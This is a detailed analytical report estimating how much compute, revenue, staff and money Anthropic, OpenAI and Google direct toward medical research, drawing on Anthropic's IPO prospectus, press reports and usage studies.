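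Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, describes the core business plan more specifically as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Calling it the core plan is his interpretation, and Anthropic claims much less in its general sentence about compute.

Other figures from the company support him to some extent. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, since a model can easily write code that nobody needs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, provides a better measure.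 It rates Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they warrant some caution.

So at least part of the $5.93 billion pays for AI that speeds up AI development. In Amodei's 2024 essay, the cures come after powerful AI, so he could fairly call this work the first step towards them. But it is equally the first step towards anything else a more capable model might do, and Anthropic would have commercial reasons to do it even if it had no interest in disease.

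A slowdown would make Anthropic's preferences easier to see. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Amodei called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly, although Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace. A coordinated slowdown might free some research compute, and the company would have to decide whether to give it to biologists or sell it to customers.

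### Commitments that run to 2045

Anthropic has contracted for far more compute than it now uses. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Published totals for all its compute deals vary widely because they count different things.

The lowest total comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic left the total blank in the public version, which appeared on 26 October, and journalists calculated their own. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the document and got $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch also reached a maximum of $807 billion, according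 to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

The $807 billion combines several kinds of obligation. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion even if it never uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The sum also includes $145 billion to $170 billion for future capacity, for which the company has not committed to a fixed dollar amount.

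Anthropic gave its own total as $895.4 billion in its amended prospectus of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the version filed eight days later. According to Observer, the later figure covers purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, which Mint reports separately.

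Without the unpriced capacity, the Tom's Hardware sum falls to $637 billion, about $264 billion less than Anthropic's figure, so the gap between the two totals is wider than it looks. Some of the difference probably comes from contracts that Anthropic signed later or mentioned in October without describing. Nolan reports that much of the November total relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to run Claude on its own dedicated infrastructure instead of relying on cloud companies. Adding the unpriced arrangements to Anthropic's figure gives a little over $1 trillion.

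About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and much of the rest runs to 2045, so the total isn't comparable with a single year's medical budget. The amount due in the year to September 2027 is $70.7 billion, about 1.8 times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

The contracts affect how freely Anthropic can give compute to medicine. CNA reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. If demand disappoints, Anthropic could let biologists use idle chips at almost no extra cost. But a company with bills this large needs most of its chips to earn money, and it would be under the most pressure to find paying work for them when demand was low.

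### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the best figures for its compute come from leaks and outside estimates. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and other research, and only a minority paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

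By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing power, equivalent to roughly 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Its computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Research took about 70% of it in 2024, but in 2025 research and serving users took roughly equal shares. OpenAI has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing.

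Altman thought that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might "figure out how to cure cancer." That is about five times what OpenAI was using at the time. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing power it uses for cancer research or any other branch of medicine.

The 2025 total is less certain in dollars. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites an audited statement, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, that put OpenAI's costs for the year at $34 billion. Close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. About $17 billion is therefore a rough estimate of the Microsoft part of the compute bill, but it is probably too high because Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue.

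Estimates built on leaks can be fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. Anthropic's draft prospectus later showed $7.3 billion of spending on computing capacity that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, so the estimated total was within 7%. That is some reason to trust Epoch AI's work on OpenAI, though it doesn't confirm the split between research and serving.

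DeepMind's computing power is even harder to measure, because Google's chips also run Search, YouTube and a cloud business. Google's total spending on data centres is therefore a poor guide to DeepMind's share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the compute each developer uses instead of what its parent owns. On that basis, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had more compute than any other frontier developer in 2025. Alphabet does not publish DeepMind's total compute, how it is divided between research and serving, or how much goes to biology. It also publishes no figure for Isomorphic Labs, where nearly all the compute would presumably count as medical.

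Even the largest developers use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of operational compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Drug companies and universities can rent chips too, so a frontier developer that neglected medicine would not be withholding most of the compute medicine could use.

### How much of Anthropic's compute could count as medical

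Without a breakdown by field, it is only possible to calculate a range for medicine's share of compute. This example assumes that 5% of the compute Anthropic uses to serve paying customers supports medical work, such as summarizing patient records or searching the literature for drug targets. No company has published the real figure. The result then depends on how much of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use also counts as medical.

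| Share of training, research and internal use counted as medical | Medical compute, first half of 2026 | Share of the $8.95 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.12 billion | 1.3% |
| 5%, in line with serving | $0.42 billion | 4.6% |
| All | $6.05 billion | 68% |

Changing the assumption about customers makes much less difference. If medical work were 20% of paid serving rather than 5%, the top row would rise to 5.3% and the bottom row to 72%. Even if all paid serving were medical, serving alone could not bring the medical share above 27%.

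Both ends of the range are defensible. The 1.3% figure excludes training that Anthropic would have done even without medical customers, while the 68% figure includes it because no hospital could use Claude if Anthropic had not trained it.

Accountants have the same problem with a railway line that carries both passengers and freight. Both need the track, and there is no single correct way to divide the cost of laying it. The middle row uses a common compromise, dividing the shared cost in proportion to use.

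Both ends of the range are flawed measures of priority. The 68% may reflect how much spending could eventually benefit medicine, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic puts medicine ahead of anything else, because the same argument would credit the same $5.93 billion to law, advertising or game design. The 1.3% leaves out any biology projects inside the research budget, and that amount isn't zero, since Anthropic says it has made biological discoveries with Claude. The 1.3% could also be too high, if medical customers use less than 5%.

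The same assumption gives OpenAI a range of about 2.5% to 53% for 2025. Its upper figure is lower than Anthropic's only because OpenAI used a larger share of its compute to serve users, which has nothing to do with how much it cares about disease. There is no public breakdown of Google DeepMind's compute from which to estimate a range.

Anthropic could narrow its range without revealing much to competitors. The most useful addition would be the chip-hours it gives to projects solely for biology or medicine, counted separately from general training and from Claude's work for its own staff. It could also estimate how much of its serving is medical, since it already sorts samples of Claude conversations by occupation for its Economic Index, a series of studies on how people use the model. Anthropic has also named compute allocation as one of three things it will measure for the public. These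 measurements are meant to help people follow the pace of AI development, but they could easily include a figure for biology.

Even a large yearly total would mean less if Anthropic cut its biology projects first whenever customers needed more chips, so it would also help to know what happened to those projects during shortages.

### What AlphaFold cost to train

Research that uses a small share of compute can still contribute substantially to medicine. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that the model was trained on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. The main stage took about a week and fine-tuning about four more days, for a total of roughly 34,000 core-hours.

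They don't give a price. At about a dollar per core-hour, close to Google Cloud's public price at the time, the run would have cost about $34,000. Anthropic spent that much on compute every minute in the first half of 2026. Even the $0.12 billion in the top row of the table would pay for about 3,500 such runs.

But $34,000 is the price of one training run. It excludes the other costs of developing AlphaFold, such as several years of salaries for a large research team, the earlier version of the system, and all the failed experiments. It also excludes a step that the published method depends on. The researchers first trained a network on known protein structures, used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, and then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of the known structures and the most reliable predictions.

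By far the largest omission is the data. The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. Jumper and colleagues note that laboratories worldwide had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, and that a single structure can take months or years. Stephen Burley and colleagues at the archive's American branch estimate that redoing one structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, replacing all 100,000 would cost about $10 billion, roughly 300,000 times the price of the training run. Governments and charities paid for most of this work, and anyone, including DeepMind, could download the results for free.

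## Finding which products earn the money

A developer with compute bills this large depends on its paying customers, whatever its leaders would prefer to work on. Revenue is good evidence of that dependence if one knows who pays, what they buy, and how much the company would lose by neglecting them.

Revenue doesn't show what a company spends its money on, since profits from software can pay for a biology laboratory. It also excludes anything a company gives away. DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions online for free, so one of the most useful things a frontier developer has done for biology barely appears in any company's sales.

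### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. It grew about twelvefold in 2025, and was higher in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic revised S-1*, except the figure for the first quarter of 2026, which is the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
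|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic therefore took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months to September, but most of that is an accounting charge that grows when the company's valuation rises.

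Businesses supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, which calls the income "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic expects most of it to keep coming from customers who pay by use. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many of these customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending or cancel at any time.

Anthropic's five largest customers, which it has not named, accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

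Spending that grows this fast can also stall. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* also raises the possibility that demand for the company's coding tool and other products is nearing saturation. Customers may also be tiring of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain consultancy survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI.

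Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic would soon lose a noticeable amount of revenue if its models fell behind at the work these businesses pay for, but it would probably lose little at first if they fell behind in biology.

### How much comes from coding

Programming is the best-documented part of that work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a run rate above $500 million in August 2025, out of a company total above $5 billion, according to Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). By October it had reached almost $1 billion out of nearly $7 billion, according to Inc. Russia, which cites Reuters. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a run rate of $2.5 billion for Claude Code, a figure PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) also gives, and $14 billion for the whole company. Claude Code's share of the run rate therefore rose from about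 10% to 18% in six months.

These shares are minimums for coding as a whole. Other software companies buy Claude by the token and build it into their own programming tools, and their payments don't count as Claude Code revenue. Coding's full share could be much higher than 18%, but Anthropic's reported figures don't divide revenue by purpose.

In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, the Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan calls coding Anthropic's "best-proven use case", followed by cybersecurity, then financial and legal research. He thinks the company "hasn't figured out yet" how life sciences will become lucrative. Khan ranks these uses by how well proven they are, not by sales, but his order suggests that an investor valuing Anthropic on its present business would give medicine little weight.

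Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. Based on nine months' revenue, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. No comparable estimate has emerged for its revenue from drug companies.

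Anthropic describes its future market just as broadly. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company effectively put the opportunity at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of knowledge workers' labor worldwide in 2025. Those workers include medical researchers, along with accountants, lawyers and programmers.

Anthropic's dependence on coding also gives it a commercial reason to move into medicine. PitchBook warns that Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if companies' demand for coding tools levelled off or they spread their spending across specialist tools. Lloyd Price, the mergers adviser who called the industry's interest in health a hearts-and-minds play, also told Axios that life sciences would diversify these companies' revenue. Either a desire to cure disease or a desire to sell to another rich industry could explain an expansion into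 biology.

### OpenAI's subscriptions, business sales and advertising

Leaked accounts described by Cape Fear Advisors put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) also reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about twice its revenue.

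The Straits Times cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently. Much of the difference concerns sales through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 by selling Claude to their own customers, according to the Hindustan Times. They keep a fee, but Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the fee as an expense. The fees Anthropic pays to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so subtracting them would lower its half-year revenue by at least a sixth. OpenAI reportedly counts only its own share of what Microsoft sells.

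OpenAI has not published how its revenue divides between subscriptions, business sales and advertising, but the number of ChatGPT subscribers gives a rough range for the first two. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. If they paid an average of $10 a month, they would bring in $3 billion a quarter, or 30% of revenue. At $20 a month, the American price of the standard Plus plan, the share would be 60%. Most of the rest would come from business sales, because advertising was still small.

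OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and shows them to users on the free tier and the cheap Go plan, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. By the end of August, ads were bringing in $1 billion in annualized revenue, about 2.5% of the company's total, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. That report also cites an estimate by Similarweb, a web analytics firm, that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad. Anthropic has publicly resisted putting ads in Claude.

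The latest annualized run rate for ChatGPT ad revenue is $3 billion, which OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave in early December. It followed a spike on Cyber Monday (30 November), and the rate before the holiday period was $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Because the $3 billion rate was taken just after a shopping holiday, it overstates revenue in an ordinary month.

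OpenAI's own forecasts were higher. In April it told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). If the business grew steadily between the reported run rates, it will have earned roughly $1 billion in 2026, well short of the $2.5 billion forecast. The $100 billion forecast is about two and a half times OpenAI's current total revenue. At that level, the company would depend mainly on advertisers, who pay to reach people about to buy something.

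OpenAI has been quick to close consumer products that disappointed it. In September 2025, it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, and Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. It shelved Instant Checkout six months later and gave up Sora in 2026. Altman has defended products of this kind as a way to help pay for research.

The products that followed were mostly for offices. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for jobs such as processing invoices, and the company has begun selling a version of ChatGPT for investment banking and equity research. Closing a failed product can free chips and staff for better uses, including medicine. But a company that gives a shopping feature six months to succeed would have to judge a drug programme by a different standard, because the drug would take more than a decade to earn anything.

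### Google

Google's AI revenue can hardly be separated from the rest of its revenue. Alphabet reports its sales in three main groups: Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube; Google Cloud; and Other Bets, which are younger businesses. A better Gemini model might bring in more Search advertising, paid subscriptions or cloud customers, but the accounts don't show how much of any increase came from the model. Google Cloud also sells Claude, so some of its AI income depends on a competitor's model.

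Isomorphic Labs belongs to Other Bets, along with the self-driving car company Waymo, so its income doesn't appear separately either.

The revenue Google would lose by neglecting a product is easier to identify. Alphabet had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from advertising. Google can therefore pay for medical research without selling AI to hospitals or drug makers, while OpenAI and Anthropic would need money from investors or their other customers. Google's strongest commercial reason to improve its models is still to protect Search.

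### What people use the models for

Usage studies fill part of the gap because they cover free users and count activities that no company reports as a line of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both published large ones in September 2025.

OpenAI's researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They used a language model to sort messages by topic so no person had to read them. Writing made up about 24% of messages and computer programming about 4%. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up just under 6%, a category that includes questions about skin cream as well as symptoms. The study covered only personal accounts, and its list of topics did not include scientific research.

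For its Economic Index, Anthropic took a million conversations from Claude's chat service in August 2025 and matched them to a US government list of work tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of them, compared with less than 8% on ChatGPT, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025). Scientific tasks made up about 7%, and Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest* notes that their share was growing. That category includes physics and the social sciences as well as biology, so medical research must have been well below 7%.

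Anthropic also looked at use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software, which is closer to where its money comes from. Coding's share was higher there, at 44%, and about 77% of the tasks were fully automated. A January 2026 edition had similar results, with coding making up about a third of chats and nearly half of business traffic.

Shares of conversations are only a rough guide to shares of revenue. Someone who asks about a rash might use a few hundred tokens and pay nothing, while a programming agent that runs overnight can use millions, all billed to an employer. Coding therefore probably makes up a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than of its conversations, and health questions probably make up a smaller share of ChatGPT's revenue than of its conversations.

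### What companies sell under the name of health

When a developer says its health business is growing, the growth could come from products that advise patients, handle hospital paperwork, or help drug makers do research. Only the research products are closely related to the promised cures.

Health advice is the most widely used of these products. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and it launched ChatGPT Health, where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. Good advice can save lives, for example by persuading someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but it does so by getting people to existing treatments. Health advice isn't an obvious source of advertising revenue, because OpenAI said when it announced its advertising plans that it would keep ads away from health topics. It can still make people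 more willing to pay for a subscription.

Hospitals, clinics and insurers are the customers for AI that handles paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products for them in January 2026, for jobs such as drafting clinical letters and checking whether an insurer will cover a treatment. AI scribes are a related product that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note. Doctors often like scribes because they leave less typing for the evening.

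Documentation software can also make care more expensive. American insurers generally pay more for a visit when the notes record more problems or more complicated decisions. More complete notes from an AI scribe can therefore justify a higher bill for the same visit. Axios reports that scribes and similar software are already raising costs in this way, but it gives no figure and cites no study. Electronic records raised a similar concern in 2012, when the US health secretary and attorney general warned hospital associations that some providers seemed to be using them to inflate their bills. Some of the extra charges may be legitimate, for work that doctors had always done and forgotten to write down, though insurers and patients still pay more.

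Research tools are the smallest of the three by number of users. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a workbench for pharmaceutical researchers, to build up its business with drug companies, according to MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO*. Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's commercial team for healthcare and life sciences, said at the launch that Claude could help with the work and "even run it".

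Drug companies also buy AI for work other than research. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude for Life Science Teams*, carries endorsements from two customers. Genentech describes its use of Claude in laboratories and a plan for labs that run themselves. Bristol Myers Squibb talks of unlocking knowledge "for every employee", which would include people in marketing, finance and law. The page also offers help through to "the final submission", which in this industry usually means documents for a regulator. Faster submissions could bring a medicine to patients sooner, but a large contract with a drug maker may still pay mostly for ordinary office work. To show how much it earned from the search for cures, a developer would have to report research use separately from its pharmaceutical customers' other uses.

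### How a developer could earn from a cure

**Fees by use** are the simplest method, and Anthropic already relies on them. A drug maker pays for the tokens its researchers use, and the developer earns the same amount whether or not the project produces a medicine. The developer gets its money immediately, but receives very little of the value if the project succeeds. Khan thinks a company like Eli Lilly would pay "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" to make its arthritis drug 2% better, probably far more than the tokens would cost.

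With **a licence**, the developer charges for access instead. A drug maker might pay a fixed annual sum for a model adapted to its own data, or for exclusive use of a system in one disease. This makes the developer's income steadier, but it still doesn't depend on whether patients benefit.

**A share of discoveries** would tie a developer's income to its medical results. Isomorphic Labs works partly on this basis. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion more if its work met agreed milestones, plus royalties on any drugs sold. About 97% of the stated value depended on results.

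OpenAI has shown interest in similar terms. In January 2026 Friar wrote on the company's website that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, OpenAI would share in the value created through licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing. She was describing possible future terms and gave no percentages. Such terms would be good evidence that OpenAI expected its models to produce working medicines, since it would be giving up some certain income for a share of any success. Customers might well refuse, particularly if a competitor offered an equally good model for a fee alone.

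A developer that made **its own drugs** could keep most of the profit, but it would also have to pay for the work, including the many candidates that fail. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic intends to do preclinical work in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive. RedState's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), a critical article on a conservative site, reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, has said the company won't run human trials for now. Anthropic would therefore need a partner to take any promising compound further, and the partner would expect a large part of the proceeds.

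Medicine is hard to justify on revenue alone, partly because of the sums involved. If a drug sells $1 billion a year and the AI developer receives a 5% royalty, the developer earns $50 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Only about one in thirteen drugs that enter trials would get that far, and the first payment would be more than ten years away. A developer that owned the drug outright could earn much more. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda earns about $30 billion a year, more than five months of Anthropic's revenue at that quarter's pace, but very few medicines have ever sold so well.

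Anthropic's biology work could also be commercially valuable without producing a drug. RedState quotes Stephanie Walter, of the analyst firm HyperFRAME Research, as saying that the work gives Anthropic "a direct feedback loop and potentially valuable proprietary data for improving Claude". Such data could make Claude more attractive to every pharmaceutical customer, even if all of Anthropic's own compounds failed. It also raises a concern for those customers, because, according to RedState, Anthropic has yet to explain what it keeps from its partners' work or how it may use their discoveries.

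## Adding up the money and staff given to medicine

Anthropic does most of its medical research inside the company, by hiring biologists and buying small biotech firms. OpenAI's largest identifiable sums for medical research come from the OpenAI Foundation, while Google relies mainly on Isomorphic Labs.

Adding up the sums takes care because companies use words such as "investment" and "commitment" for money at different stages. Money is spent once cash or shares have changed hands, committed once a company or donor has approved it for a particular recipient, and pledged when someone has only announced that they intend to give it. OpenAI calls its $25 billion for health and AI resilience a "commitment", but most of it has no named recipient yet, so it is still a pledge.

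A founder who gives away a personal fortune may do a great deal for medicine, but the gift doesn't show that the founder's company puts medicine ahead of other uses for its staff and chips.

### Anthropic's acquisitions, laboratory and drug programmes

In January 2026, Kauderer-Abrams called healthcare and life sciences one of Anthropic's largest strategic bets, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Anthropic doesn't report its spending on these fields separately, so the best evidence comes from individual deals.

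The only deal with a reported price is Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a New York start-up, for about $400 million in Anthropic shares. Press reports gave that figure in April 2026, but neither company had confirmed it to Fierce Biotech. Coefficient was about eight months old and was building AI models for biology. *Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) reports that most of Coefficient's team had worked on computational biology at the drug company Genentech.

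Anthropic paid about $67 million for each of Coefficient's six employees. The shares went to the start-up's owners, so the price didn't fund any experiments. It reflects how much Anthropic wanted the team, and the research will cost extra. Buntz puts the price at roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its February funding round. The six people were a similar share of Anthropic's workforce. Anthropic reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past 12 months, according to Mint, which implies about 5,300 employees.

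In July, Anthropic bought an even smaller company, Mithril Medicine of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It announced the deal on 27 October, the day after the date on its public prospectus. The price is not publicly known. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only employee, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026), he also used part-time scientific consultants and 11 outside laboratories, which made antibodies and ran tests in cells and mice. Claude helped him coordinate the experiments, data and logistics.

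Mithril's two programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes. They target rare forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that gradually weaken the muscles. Neither has reached human trials, and Anthropic says one of the compounds could be ready for them in late 2028 at the earliest, according to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*. At the average pace of trials, that drug would reach patients in about 2039, so Anthropic or a partner would have to keep funding it for more than a decade.

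These programmes fit Anthropic's June plan for preclinical work on unprofitable diseases, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. This work is probably the best evidence from Anthropic's medical activities that it cares about more than sales, because a drug for a few thousand patients is unlikely to earn much compared with its software business. However, preclinical work is also the cheapest part of drug development.

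Kauderer-Abrams confirmed to Reuters that Anthropic has a wet lab, a place for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Robots controlled by Claude will do some of the work there, and outside partners will do more elsewhere. A company spokesperson said the lab was "not for drug discovery specifically" (Deutscher, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, 2026). So even if Anthropic published the lab's budget, only part of it would count as spending on medicine.

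Anthropic also works with six organisations that develop drugs, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines. Infobae reports that the company uses these partnerships to learn what its models do well and badly. The partners get help with their drugs and Anthropic gets a better product, so the full cost should not be counted as a gift to medicine. The same is true of its partnership with the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle. The institute expects AI agents to cut some research tasks from months to hours (*Partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research and help cure disease*, 2026).

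Claude Science, the workbench for drug researchers, is even harder to count. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* cites the medical news site STAT as saying that no other AI developer had launched such a platform while also developing drugs. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* describes faster scientific progress as "a core part" of the company's public benefit mission. But drug companies pay for these tools. If the tools earn more than they cost, Anthropic will have made money from medicine overall, though patients may still benefit.

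### Free credits and looser restrictions for biologists

Free credits for researchers can cost a developer much less than their face value. Since 2025, Anthropic has given some scientists, mainly in biology, free credits to use its models. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue, so $20,000 of credits would cost it about $2,900 at that rate. The opportunity cost could be much higher, because when every chip is busy, a scientist using free credits takes capacity that a paying customer would have used. The credits then cost Anthropic close to the full $20,000.

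Whether a model will answer researchers' questions can matter more to them than its price. Frontier models refuse some questions about biology because the answers could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic put strict safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after it concluded that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", Axios reports. The software that screens requests can't always distinguish a malicious user from a virologist working on a vaccine, so legitimate researchers get refusals too.

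One solution is to check who a researcher is and where they work, then relax the restrictions for them. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* reports that Anthropic was developing access controls alongside its screening software. For a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, such access could be worth more than any discount. It doesn't belong in a table of spending, though, because the developer gives up no money and is relaxing a restriction it had good reason to impose.

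### OpenAI's models and Isomorphic's $2.1 billion

OpenAI has built a few models for biology. In 2025 it described GPT-4b micro, a small model specialised in proteins, which it made with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to approved organisations, including the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI doesn't publish what either model cost.

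The same month, OpenAI divided OpenAI for Science, the group most obviously responsible for such work, among its other research teams, and the group's leader, Kevin Weil, left the company. This could mean that science had lost an advocate within OpenAI, or that the company now expected all its researchers to work on it. Either way, outsiders no longer had a team whose size they could track from year to year.

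Altman had separately invested $180 million of his own money in Retro. That is more than some of the charitable grants below, but it is a private investment, so it doesn't count as OpenAI's spending or charity.

Isomorphic's $2.1 billion is the largest sum that any company linked to a frontier developer has for drug discovery alone. Axios reports that Isomorphic will use it to hire more AI and clinical staff. The money comes from investors who expect a return. Isomorphic has received it but not spent most of it, and it will presumably last several years. The sum is large by industry standards. Xaira Therapeutics, another AI drug company, launched in 2024 with $1 billion, according to Buntz, and the chip maker Nvidia and Eli Lilly are building a $1 billion laboratory together.

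Developing a new drug costs billions of dollars, as Deutscher notes. At typical costs, Isomorphic's $2.1 billion might pay for one approved medicine, once failures are included. The company's pharmaceutical partners can pay for later stages of development, and Isomorphic hopes that AI will make the early stages cheaper. Without both the partners' money and those savings, $2.1 billion would contribute little towards the end of disease that Hassabis envisions.

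### The OpenAI Foundation's pledge and its grants

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. News reports often describe the whole sum as a pledge to cure disease. OpenAI didn't say how much each area would get, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out that it gave no time frame. The Foundation could therefore meet its commitment while spending $20 billion of the money on AI resilience over thirty years.

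For most of its life the nonprofit gave away little. It made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to WTOP News, and awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to the tax filing described by Slashdot. Much of the 2025 money probably went to community groups through a $50 million fund it launched that year. The 2025 figure is low partly because the nonprofit began the year with about $14 million and received its enormous stake in OpenAI only in late October.

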